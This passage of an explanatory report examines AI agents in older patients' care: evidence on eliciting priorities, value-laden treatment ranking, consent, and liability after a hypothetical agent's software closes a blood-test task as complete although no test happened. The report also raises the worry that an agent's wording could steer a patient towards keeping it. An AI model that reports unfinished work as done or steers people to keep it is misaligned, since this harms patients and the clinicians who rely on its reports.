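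The first trial, published in 2019, had 366 patients aged 65 or over with several chronic conditions. It compared a primary care practice whose clinicians had trained in the method with one that continued usual care, according to Healio's *Intervention may reduce treatment burden in patients with multiple chronic conditions* (2019). MDedge reports that the 163 patients in the trained practice were twice as likely to have drugs stopped as the 203 patients in the other practice, and that their clinicians ordered fewer tests. I.M. Matters' *Pinpoint patients' top priorities* (2021) adds that their treatment burden score fell by five points more. That is a modest difference on a scale of 0 to 150. Because the trial had only one practice in each group, other differences between the practices could also explain the results.

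In *Patient Priorities–Aligned Care for Older Adults With Multiple Conditions*, Tinetti, Hashmi and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison at two Cleveland Clinic practices in Ohio, again without assigning patients at random.

| At follow-up | Priorities care (129 patients) | Usual care (135 patients) | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment burden score (lower is better) | 12.7 | 17.9 | 0.07 |
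| Patients who said their clinician asked what they thought was best when prescribing | 72.5% | 52.1% | 0.07 |
| Patients who gave top marks for shared decisions | 58.5% | 61.9% | 0.69 |
| Days in a year in hospital, in other care away from home, or dead | 8.7 | 13.4 | 0.27 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Differences as large as the first two would each arise about 7% of the time if the method had no effect. The pandemic forced the researchers to halve the planned number of patients, so they could easily have missed a real benefit. The fourth measure is the closest to Margaret's goal, and almost five extra days at home a year would be worth having, but the result is too uncertain to count on. The trial did not measure falls. Tinetti and colleagues also cite three reviews of similar methods, which found no improvement in quality of life or use of healthcare.

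Before medication reviews in a Dutch pilot, family doctors asked patients to rank outcomes such as staying alive and keeping their independence. *Outcome prioritisation tool for medication review in older patients with multimorbidity* reports that stopping drugs seemed harder for patients who put independence or survival first than for those who wanted symptom relief. Margaret puts independence first, so she may be reluctant to give up tablets that she believes are keeping her well.

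A patient's priority can also call for a drug that threatens another of her goals. *Impact of eliciting treatment priorities on analgesic prescribing in older patients* analysed a trial of 403 older people taking many drugs, 44% of whom named pain as a priority. Prescriptions for most painkillers decreased during the study, but those for strong opioids, which can cause falls, increased in both trial groups.

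The evidence therefore supports asking patients about their priorities as a way to reduce unwanted treatment, and perhaps the burden of treatment. It doesn't yet show that patients live better or longer as a result. *Team approach to polypharmacy evaluation and reduction* sets out a randomised trial of 360 people over 70 that combines stated priorities with a plan for stopping drugs. Its main outcome is the number of drugs, which matters to Margaret only as a means to an end.

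### Whose values rank the treatments

An agent that ranks treatments has to use some measure of what is better. McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, examined Watson for Oncology, a system IBM sold to cancer doctors. It sorted treatments into those to recommend, consider or avoid, and ranked them by how long patients survived without disease. McDougall, a bioethicist at the University of Melbourne, objected that many patients would trade some of that time for comfort. The doctor could still discuss the patient's wishes, she argued, but only in response to a list already ordered by someone else's values. She also feared that doctors and patients would take the top treatment for the medically correct answer and not notice that the ranking depended on a value judgment.

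Invented numbers for Margaret make the objection concrete. Suppose another blood pressure tablet would lower her risk of a stroke over three years from 10% to 8% and raise her risk of a fall that breaks a bone from 12% to 15%. If she considers a stroke w times as bad as such a fall, the tablet is worth taking when:

2 × w > 3

She should take the treatment if w = 3 and refuse it if w = 1. An agent that counts only strokes gives falls a weight of zero, which its developers may never have thought of as a choice, so it will recommend the treatment to everyone.

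Di Nucci, in *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, replied that McDougall had criticised one version of one product. He argued that software that can handle large amounts of data is better placed than an overworked oncologist to include each patient's values. He also distinguished advice from decisions, arguing that patients have a right to take part in the decision but that the system only supplies evidence for it.

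McDougall had herself called for "value-flexible" AI driven by patients' own values, so she and Di Nucci disagree less than it seems about what software could do. Language models make the idea more practical than it was in 2019, because they can ask Margaret about strokes and falls in ordinary conversation. Di Nucci's second point is weaker for agents, because when an agent changes a dose itself, as ARPA-H wants its heart failure agent to do, its ranking of the options becomes the decision.

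Finally, he worried that mixing a patient's views into the calculation could make the advice opaque and no longer purely medical. A clinic could largely avoid this by having the agent present its advice in two parts, first the expected effect of each option on strokes, falls and survival, then how the options rank when those effects are weighted by Margaret's priorities. Her doctor could check the first part and Margaret could correct the second. *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* similarly argues that patients need to understand why a ranking that trades length of life against comfort is acceptable.

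Researchers have done little to test whether current agents respect preferences in this way. AMIE's examiners scored how it weighed preferences, but a case writer had decided in advance what each patient wanted. A harder test would give an agent the same medical record for two patients with opposite goals and check whether the plans differed where those goals should change the treatment. It should include patients who don't mention their goals until asked.

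### Setting the goal

People often make three claims to defend a role for humans in Margaret's care: only she can set the goal, a clinician must help interpret it, and a person must deliver certain news. The evidence for each claim is different.

The first claim, that doctors are poor at guessing what patients want, has the best support. In the opioid analysis, the researchers compared patients' statements that pain was a priority with what their doctors recorded at a medication review. Agreement was 0.118 on the kappa scale, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Some patients may have changed their minds between the two dates, but that would strengthen the case for asking again. *Health outcome priorities of people with multiple long-term conditions* recommends asking at every consultation.

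An agent that infers Margaret's goals from her record would probably do no better than her doctors, since the record contains what they wrote. Her clinic could instead store her goals in her own words in a fixed place in the record. *Dissemination of Patient Priorities Care* (Ritchey, Kiefer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the US veterans' health system has created record templates for this purpose. An agent could read such a template before proposing anything.

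### When she can't decide, or her daughter speaks for her

The claim needs to change if Margaret loses capacity, which is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a decision. Paternalism means acting for a person's good against her expressed wishes. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* distinguishes soft paternalism, where the person can't properly judge her own interests, from hard paternalism, where she can. If Margaret understands and accepts the risk of living alone, an agent that keeps pressing her to move is closer to hard paternalism, even if it only sends reminders.

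Capacity concerns one decision at one time. She may be able to say she wants to stay at home but not to compare two heart drugs, and an infection may confuse her for a week. An agent that talks with her daily could be the first to notice that her answers have changed. It should treat sudden confusion as a possible emergency, because low blood sugar can cause it, and get a person to her quickly. A clinician should then assess her capacity, because an agent that did so could remove her right to refuse its proposals.

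Suppose Margaret's daughter wants her to move into a care home and tells the agent that her mother "would want everything done". The clinic has to know whether the daughter has legal authority and for which decisions. Even if she does, the clinic should ask what Margaret would choose, which may differ from what would ease her daughter's worry. Relatives also know things that clinicians don't. Steinman quotes the wife of an older patient who looked through some of his medicines and concluded, "It's better to pull it out."

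It is easier to ask patients about their priorities while they can still answer. *Health Priorities Identification for Individuals Living With Dementia and Their Caregivers* (Banks and Blaum, 2024) describes work in which people with dementia and their carers identify priorities together, partly so that the carer can make better decisions later. An agent could keep a dated record of what Margaret said and why. Her daughter and doctor would then have her own reasons to guide them, though a remark she made to the agent on a bad evening shouldn't bind them.

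### Turning the goal into treatment

The second claim, that a clinician must help to interpret the goal, combines two jobs. One is to find out what the patient wants. This doesn't require a doctor, since the staff who did it by telephone in the Cleveland trial included a nurse and a care coordinator. *Leveraging an Electronic Health Record Patient Portal* notes that many clinics have no trained person available, and describes a test of ways for patients to work out their goals through a website. An agent could plausibly do this job too, and would have more time for it than a nurse.

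Patients' first answers can be misleading, however. *Precision medicine for older adults with multimorbidity* distinguishes goals, such as remaining at home, from the values behind them, such as self-sufficiency. If Margaret's stairs become too dangerous, a ground-floor flat with a carer nearby might give her most of what she values. An agent that stored "stay at home" as a fixed target would count the move as a failure.

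The other job is to work out what the goal means for her treatment, and here the claim is stronger. How she weighs strokes against falls depends partly on facts she doesn't have, such as how often each one leads to a care home. Someone has to explain these facts and then decide whether to cut gliclazide or zopiclone first. Software might eventually do some of this, but the errors that Normand and colleagues found in a model's medication reviews are a good reason to leave the final plan with a clinician for now.

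### News a person should deliver

The third claim concerns moments such as telling Margaret that her heart failure has reached its last stage, or that she can't safely live alone. Campos and colleagues cite an analysis in which most patients and carers said they valued empathy, respect for patients as individuals and for their choices, a bond with the clinician, good communication, and patience. They also cite a survey in which six in ten people said they would be uncomfortable if their own clinician relied on AI. But in another study, raters found a chatbot's written answers to medical questions more empathetic than doctors' answers.

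Sounding kind in writing is therefore a weak reason to insist on a person. A better reason is that a nurse in the room can see that Margaret has stopped listening, wait, and phone her daughter. A doctor who tells her she can't go home can also hear her objection and change the plan. These advantages don't prove that a person must always deliver the news. Some patients want a test result the minute it arrives, and Margaret could say in advance which news she would accept from the agent. If she hasn't, the clinic should assume she wants to hear it from a person.

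### A doctor who has known her for years

Observational studies have repeatedly found fewer emergency admissions and deaths among people who stay with the same family doctor for years. They can't show that keeping the same doctor is the cause, because these people may also have more settled lives, and serious illness can force people to move and change doctors.

Several things could explain the link, and an agent could provide some of them better than others. It could remember that amlodipine made Margaret's ankles swell in 2024, notice that nobody had repeated her kidney test, and tell a locum doctor why her blood pressure target is unusually loose. If memory explains most of the benefit of continuity, an agent could bring much of it to patients who see a different doctor each time.

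Other parts of what a long-term doctor provides are harder for an agent to supply. A doctor who has known Margaret for fifteen years may recognise that she says "not too bad" when she is very ill. The doctor has seen her kitchen and can persuade a cardiologist to leave a dose unchanged. Margaret may also admit to a fall because she trusts the person asking, though some patients would find it easier to tell a program. Researchers could test which parts matter by giving an agent to patients who rarely see the same doctor and comparing them with patients who usually do.

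A clinic could also lose continuity by adopting an agent. If the agent handles every small question for a year, her doctor will know her less well when a serious one comes up.

### Consent to months of changes

An agent may change Margaret's treatment fifty times in a year in response to future readings, so nobody can describe every change to her beforehand, as they could describe an operation. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare*, reviewed 21 articles and found that hidden or paternalistic recommendations could weaken consent. The remedies they collected include consent procedures that state how much the AI decides for itself, and a clinician who explains its recommendations in light of the patient's life. The review doesn't test whether these proposals improve patients' understanding.

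For Margaret, consent should cover at least the following:

- which changes the agent may make alone, such as one extra furosemide tablet, and which need a clinician, such as stopping a heart drug
- the goal and targets it works towards, in words she would use herself
- what it reads and remembers, and what her daughter can see
- who answers at night, and how soon
- what happens to the arrangement if she loses capacity
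- how she can pause it or leave, and who then does its work

The patient can't settle all this for the year by signing a form in January, because how much initiative the agent should take changes with her condition. Lin and colleagues warn that an agent that always defers to a patient may ask too much of her when she is ill and tired, while one that always directs her may gradually reduce her independence. The clinic should therefore ask her again after events that change what she agreed to, such as a fall, a hospital stay, a new diagnosis or an update that gives the agent more freedom. It should also ask at fixed intervals, because she may change her mind without any such event.

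These conversations should be short, and the agent shouldn't be the only one to hold them, since its wording could steer Margaret towards keeping it. A nurse could show her the last three changes the agent made and ask whether she would have wanted each one. If she can't say what the agent does, her signed consent is out of date, and the clinic should return the agent to only giving advice until someone has talked it through with her.

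## Who answers for an injury caused by an agent's decision

Margaret might consent to every kind of change an agent can make and still be harmed by one. Her consent wouldn't determine who has to explain the injury or who pays for it. The law is unsettled, partly because few such cases have reached a court, and a lot depends on the details of who did what.

### A missed potassium test

Daniel, a hypothetical 71-year-old patient, has heart failure and reduced kidney function. He takes 25 mg a day of spironolactone, a heart drug that can raise potassium. On 2 March his potassium is 4.8 mmol/L, which is normal, and his clinic's agent raises the dose to 50 mg. The clinic's protocol requires a blood test one week after any dose increase.

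The agent orders the test and texts Daniel, and the software then marks the follow-up as complete. Daniel feels well, can't get a lift to the laboratory and doesn't go. His name never appears on the clinic's list of overdue tests, and the nurse who used to phone patients after a dose change has moved to other work. On 23 March he collapses with a potassium of 6.9, high enough to disturb the heart's rhythm, and spends five days in hospital.

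In one version of the story, Dr Owen approved the new dose, along with 60 other proposals that hour. In the other, the agent changed the dose alone.

| | What went wrong | If Dr Owen approved the dose | If nobody approved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The software closed the task before a result arrived | Can argue that a doctor had the final say | Has a much weaker argument |
| Clinic | It stopped the phone calls and allowed a minute per proposal | May answer for its staff and its follow-up | May also answer for letting the agent act alone |
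| Doctor | She may have overlooked his kidney function | Answers for the approval | Answers only for any part in setting up the agent |
| Patient | He missed the test | May get less compensation | The same |

Anyone Daniel sues can argue that the test wouldn't have helped. If his potassium had already reached 5.9 by 9 March, the result would have led someone to cut the dose. But if it stayed normal until a stomach infection dehydrated him on 20 March, a test on 9 March would have shown nothing wrong. American and English courts generally require proof that the failure more likely than not caused the injury, so a 40% chance that the test would have kept him out of hospital usually wouldn't be enough. The best evidence would be a blood sample from the week of 9 March, but nobody took one.

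### Malpractice claims in the United States

An American patient who sues a doctor over an injury usually claims malpractice, which is professional negligence. Daniel would have to prove that Dr Owen owed him a duty of care, that her care fell below the accepted standard, and that this failure injured him. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from the surgical society SAGES, defines the standard as the skill and care of a reasonably competent practitioner in the same specialty.

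Dr Owen's click would count as her own decision. According to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*, most legal experts hold the professional responsible when she confirms an AI's suggestion. Dr Owen wouldn't be liable merely because the dose caused harm. Daniel's lawyers would have to show that a competent heart doctor who saw his results would have raised the dose less or made sure the blood test was done.

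The same paper also describes the opposite risk, that as AI tools become accurate and common, a doctor could be negligent for ignoring good advice. If Dr Owen had refused the increase and Daniel's heart failure had got worse, his lawyers could have asked why she overruled a system that was usually right.

In *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, Mello and Guha (2024) reviewed 803 court cases and analysed 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI or other software. In one, *Sampson v. HeartWise*, doctors relied on a heart screening program that wrongly classed a young adult with a family history of heart defects as "normal". The patient died weeks later. The court allowed a trial on the claim that the doctors should have questioned the result or reached the right one themselves. It dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer because the licence agreement left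 final decisions to the doctors and state law didn't count the developer as a healthcare provider.

Dr Owen is in much the same position as those doctors. The clinic may also be liable, perhaps on simpler grounds. In *Ambrose v. St. Joseph's Hospital*, a patient's side accused a hospital of failing to update the software on a surgical microscope. The court treated the software's work as administrative, so the patient's side could sue for ordinary negligence instead of malpractice. Keeping a list of overdue blood tests also looks administrative.

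If nobody approved the dose, Daniel has no doctor to sue for choosing it. Epocrates notes in its summary of the *JAMA* essay on autonomous AI that liability rules still assume a human is supervising. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* describes two ways to assign liability when no human is. The developer could be liable whenever an autonomous tool causes harm despite correct use. Alternatively, courts could treat the agent as a subordinate and hold the clinic liable, as they would an employer for a careless employee. Courts would have to extend the employer rule to do this, since software is not an employee.

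### Suing the company that made the agent

Product liability law lets an injured person sue the maker of a defective product, and under strict liability the person doesn't have to prove the maker was careless. *Product Liability Suits for FDA-Regulated AI/ML Software* explains that American courts have hesitated to apply product liability law to software because it is not a physical object and can look more like a service. If a court classes the agent as a service, Daniel has to prove negligence. If it classes the agent as a product, he can also claim strict liability, and he can still sue Dr Owen for malpractice.

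Courts are becoming less reluctant to treat software as a product. *AI Enters the Exam Room* (Lanphear, 2026), written for lawyers who defend companies, describes three approaches. Some judges compare each faulty feature with a physical object. Some consider the whole app, as a Florida court did when it ruled that the dating app Grindr was a product. Others allow claims about how software works but not about the content it expresses. Under this last approach, Daniel could probably sue over the follow-up tracker, but the company might argue that the advice to double his dose was information.

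He would then have to identify what was wrong with the product. Mello and Guha found that patients struggle when they can show that the software made an error but not how or why. Most states also require them to show that the injury was foreseeable and that a reasonable, safer design existed. He could find this very hard, since even the developer may not be able to explain why a language model proposed 50 mg.

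The missed test is a much better basis for a claim. The software closed a task when it should have waited for a result, and the safer design is obvious. Mello and Guha cite a similar case, *Lowe v. Cerner*, in which the court upheld a claim that a program's interface was defective because it led doctors to believe they had scheduled a medicine when they hadn't. Daniel's lawyers might do best to focus on this ordinary programming fault and say little about the AI's reasoning.

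Federal law also blocks some state injury claims over devices that the FDA has authorised, so the authorisation that ADVOCATE's agents need could make later lawsuits harder. Lanphear thinks causation may be the developers' strongest defence, especially when a patient didn't seek care. In many states, a court can reduce an award by the patient's share of the fault. If the jury valued Daniel's injury at $100,000 and put 20% of the fault on him for missing the test, he would get $80,000. His share should depend partly on whether the text message explained why the test mattered.

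Much of the remaining liability depends on contracts. *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, from the law firm HLC, suggests that developers state in marketing and training that AI is an adjunct to independent medical decisions, and cites the developer's success in *Sampson*. Mello and Guha, by contrast, advise hospitals to negotiate clauses that make the developer pay for errors in the model's output and the hospital pay for misuse. They think hospitals can get these terms because many developers are competing for their business. A small rural clinic may have less bargaining power.

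When the agent acts alone, the developer can't easily claim that a doctor had the final say, though it could still blame the clinic's settings. The AI LEAD Act, a bill from Senators Durbin and Hawley, would define AI systems as products nationwide. Lanphear thinks it is unlikely to pass.

### Stronger claims in the European Union

In the European Union, Daniel would have a stronger case against the developer. The revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product however a company supplies it, including over the internet, and treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026). He would have to prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused an injury, but not that the developer was careless.

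The directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service on or after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, so both regimes will apply for about ten years, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Each country must also write the directive into its own law. Germany published its new act on 27 October. Ireland had not published a draft by early December, although its government said it would meet the deadline.

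The new rules on evidence would help Daniel most. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that once a patient shows that a claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. Daniel could ask for the log showing when the software closed his follow-up task. If the developer refused to comply with the order, the court would presume the product was defective.

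If Daniel proves the defect and his injury is of a kind that typically results from it, the court would also presume that the defect caused the injury. The developer would then have to show that a test on 9 March would have made no difference, whereas in the United States Daniel would have to show that the test would have helped.

German courts can also order disclosure from companies and authorities that aren't part of the lawsuit, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). The supplier of the clinic's health record system might therefore have to hand over its logs. But if a third party refuses, the court does not presume a defect.

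Developers can't escape this liability through their contracts with patients. They also can't argue that a fault appeared after the sale if it came from an update under their control. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) adds that courts will consider an AI product's ability to keep learning when deciding whether it is defective. A clinic could become liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modified the agent outside the developer's control and put it back into service. Rewriting the follow-up rules might count as a substantial modification, but choosing a setting the developer offers probably wouldn't.

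The directive doesn't cover services such as medical treatment, so Daniel would still have to use national malpractice law to sue Dr Owen. A mistake by her would not reduce what the developer owes him.

The EU's AI Act aims to prevent such injuries. It requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority. Although the Act doesn't require a person to approve every dose, Dr Owen doesn't seem to have been able to oversee the software effectively, with a minute per proposal and no way to see that it had dropped the test.

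She couldn't rely on these duties yet, because an amendment in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). An agent that counts as a medical device would probably fall under the later date. The delay may also affect compensation. Under the new directive, a court presumes a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the injury, but Daniel can't invoke a rule that doesn't apply yet.

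### British rules on delegation and products

The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, lets a doctor delegate care to a suitably skilled colleague but holds the doctor responsible for the decision to delegate. A nurse or another doctor who takes on the task also answers to a regulator, but an agent doesn't, so the delegating doctor can't share professional responsibility with it in the same way. If Dr Owen worked in Britain and let the agent raise Daniel's doses on its own, the council could ask whether she had good reason to trust it, given the risk to his kidneys.

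For defective products, Britain still relies on the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implemented the EU's original directive. It imposes liability without fault, but lawmakers wrote it with physical goods in mind. In its *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025), the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, asked whether the definition of "product" should include software. On 8 October 2026 it provisionally proposed including both software and AI systems. The consultation runs until 14 January 2027, and the commission expects to finish its report late that year. The government will then decide whether to legislate, so a British patient in Daniel's position can't count on this reform for some time.

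British lawyers are also trying to clarify the existing law. SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms* describes a draft legal statement on how the 1987 Act and the rules on professional negligence apply to AI. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, which regulates medical devices, set up a commission in 2025 to advise it on rules for AI in healthcare.

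### Blame without control

Dr Owen could lose a lawsuit over a system she didn't choose, couldn't inspect and had only a minute to check. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studied automation accidents, called this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here the human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

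In *Sampson*, for example, the developer's licence gave the doctors final responsibility, and the court relied on that clause. A company could write the same clause for an agent that sends a doctor 60 proposals an hour. Xie and colleagues cite studies of human-AI teams in which people tended to take responsibility for failures while the system as a whole got the credit for successes. They also warn that oversight can become "procedural rather than substantive" when agents act with little real-time intervention.

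The opposing argument is that patients need a named person who answers for their care. Dennis Tibben, who lobbies for independent doctors in Iowa, told Iowa Public Radio that a trained human should act as a "safety check" while these models are new (*House bill would expand AI use in health care*, 2026). A doctor who could lose her licence also has a reason to refuse an agent she considers unsafe. And Daniel might want someone to sit down with him and explain what happened, which an insurance payment wouldn't provide.

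A named doctor can do these things only if she has some control over the system. In Daniel's case, the doctor saw his potassium and kidney results, so it seems fair to ask her why she approved the dose. Her screen didn't show that the software had closed the follow-up task, so it would be unfair to blame her for that. If the clinic also wants a named person to answer for the follow-up, it has to let that person see which tests are missing, decide how many patients the agent may treat, and switch the agent off. That person would more naturally be the clinic's medical director than whichever doctor is approving doses that day.

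Utah has promised not to discipline doctors who are prescribers in name only. This protects them from unfair blame, but it may leave the patient with a named prescriber who can't explain the agent's decision, and nobody else who can.

Under the EU directive, Daniel could get compensation from the developer without proving that anyone was careless. Dr Owen would then have less reason to hide what happened, though she could still face a malpractice claim.

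### A licence for clinical AI

*A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, by Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel (*JAMA*, 29 April 2026), proposes licensing agents much as states license doctors. Wachter and Emanuel disagree about whether doctors improve an AI's work, but both think autonomous agents need a licence.

Bergman explained the proposal to Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, using a rural health centre that has lost most or all of its doctors. An agent would need to do the following:

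1. It passes all three steps of the US medical licensing exam, and any relevant specialist exams, with scores at or above the median of recent human candidates.
2. It works under supervision in the clinic, as a new doctor does in residency, while clinicians review a set number of its cases.
3. It gets a licence for defined tasks in that setting. It might take histories and recommend next steps but not prescribe without a clinician.
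4. It renews the licence every year or two and stays under monitoring in between.

Congress would create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight in the Department of Health and Human Services to run the scheme, with fees from developers. The clinic would have to test the agent on its own patients, report injuries and arrange who takes over difficult cases. Bergman cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital warning system, to show that a vendor's good results don't guarantee good results in a particular hospital.

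His main argument for letting agents work alone is the shortage of doctors. AI that assists existing clinicians can help each of them see more patients, but the number of clinicians still limits the total. He thinks only agents that handle some care with little or no supervision can make up a shortfall of tens of thousands of doctors.

The exams would have done little to protect Daniel, because an agent could score highly on questions about spironolactone and still lose track of a blood test. The supervised period is a better safeguard, but only if it covers enough cases and lasts long enough for delayed harm to appear. Suppose an agent's follow-up failures injure a patient once in every 1,000 dose changes. A supervised period with 500 dose changes would have about a 61% chance of including no such injury, and about 3,000 dose changes would be needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.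 Reviewers would learn more quickly by counting missed tests, which are far more common than injuries.

Bergman's interview doesn't describe how the office would withdraw a licence, but an earlier proposal by Eric Bressman and colleagues, *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2025), describes how digital licensing boards could do so. In a table that Penn LDI reproduces, the boards could put an AI system on probation, require a patch, or suspend or revoke its licence, and would keep a public database of disciplined models. A hospital could also switch the system off locally.

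When a state suspends one doctor, colleagues can usually take over the patients, but if a board suspended an agent that thousands of clinics used, all of their patients would lose it on the same day. Clinics would therefore need spare staff or a second system, and a board that knew they had neither might hesitate to suspend the agent. Frequent updates might also mean that an agent runs on several models between annual renewals, so someone has to decide which changes are large enough to require a new test.

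Bressman and colleagues also link liability to the licence. The supervising clinician and the institution would be liable when an agent has a restricted licence or does riskier work. Liability would move to the developer as the agent gains autonomy, for example in lower-risk work. Daniel's claim would be against Dr Owen and the clinic in the first version and against the developer in the second. Patients would know whom to claim against, but the programming fault is the same in both versions, and it seems odd for the developer to escape liability because a doctor approved the dose. A scheme could avoid this by letting the clinic recover the cost from whoever made the error.

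In an editorial on Bressman's proposal, Rittenberg (2025) accepts that generative AI can make humanlike errors, such as lapses in judgment, but notes that several critical details remain unresolved.

Proposals also conflict on who should issue the licence. Bergman wants a binding federal standard and would prefer that states not certify clinical competence themselves. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill from a conservative think tank, asserts that states have authority over the practice of medicine and that regulations must not protect the economic interests of human practitioners. Iowa legislators used the institute's model legislation for a bill to license AI that diagnoses, treats or prescribes without supervision, and a House committee had advanced the bill by March 2026.

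### Who may prescribe

The *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (H.R. 238), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would let AI qualify as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if the state authorises it and the FDA has approved, cleared or authorised the technology. A waiver like Utah's would therefore not be enough by itself. The bill's sponsor introduced it in January 2025, and Modern Action, a site that tracks legislation, lists its latest step as referral to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current session ends in January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

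The bill would make the second version of Daniel's story lawful in a state that agreed to it, but permission to prescribe doesn't settle who pays for an injury. The PATIENT AI Act, a separate Senate draft, focuses more on oversight. According to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight*, it would let the FDA review software changes on a rolling basis, which could help with agents that change several times a year.

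Other legislators want to reserve these decisions for people. Delaware Public Media's *Delaware Healthcare groups support bill that says AI is not a doctor* (2026) reported in January that the state's House had voted 38 to 0, with three members absent, for a bill that would bar AI from holding a licence as a doctor, nurse or physician assistant, or using those titles. In Pennsylvania, Arvind Venkat, an emergency doctor and state representative, proposed a bill that would require a human decision maker for critical clinical decisions. It left committee in May, according to WPXI's *Allegheny County representative pushing for law to rein in AI*. Whether doubling a dose of spironolactone is "critical" could depend on the patient, but for Daniel it was.

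China already has a stricter rule for online care. Its 2022 regulations require the treating doctor to write each prescription personally and forbid using AI to generate prescriptions automatically. An online clinic there couldn't lawfully let an agent change Daniel's dose on its own. The rule is less clear about an agent that drafts a prescription for a doctor to check and sign.

*The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China* argues that when a doctor works with a more autonomous AI, the doctor should mainly supervise the process and explain it. The patient would gain decision-making power and take over some of the legal responsibility tied to the doctor's duty to inform. That is a lot to ask of someone like Daniel, who can't feel his potassium rising even if he understands a good explanation of spironolactone.

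Under a rule that reserves prescribing for doctors, Dr Owen would have been the named prescriber of Daniel's dose. He was in the first version of Daniel's story, and Daniel still ended up in hospital. To protect Daniel, a law would also have to make someone responsible for noticing that the blood test never happened.
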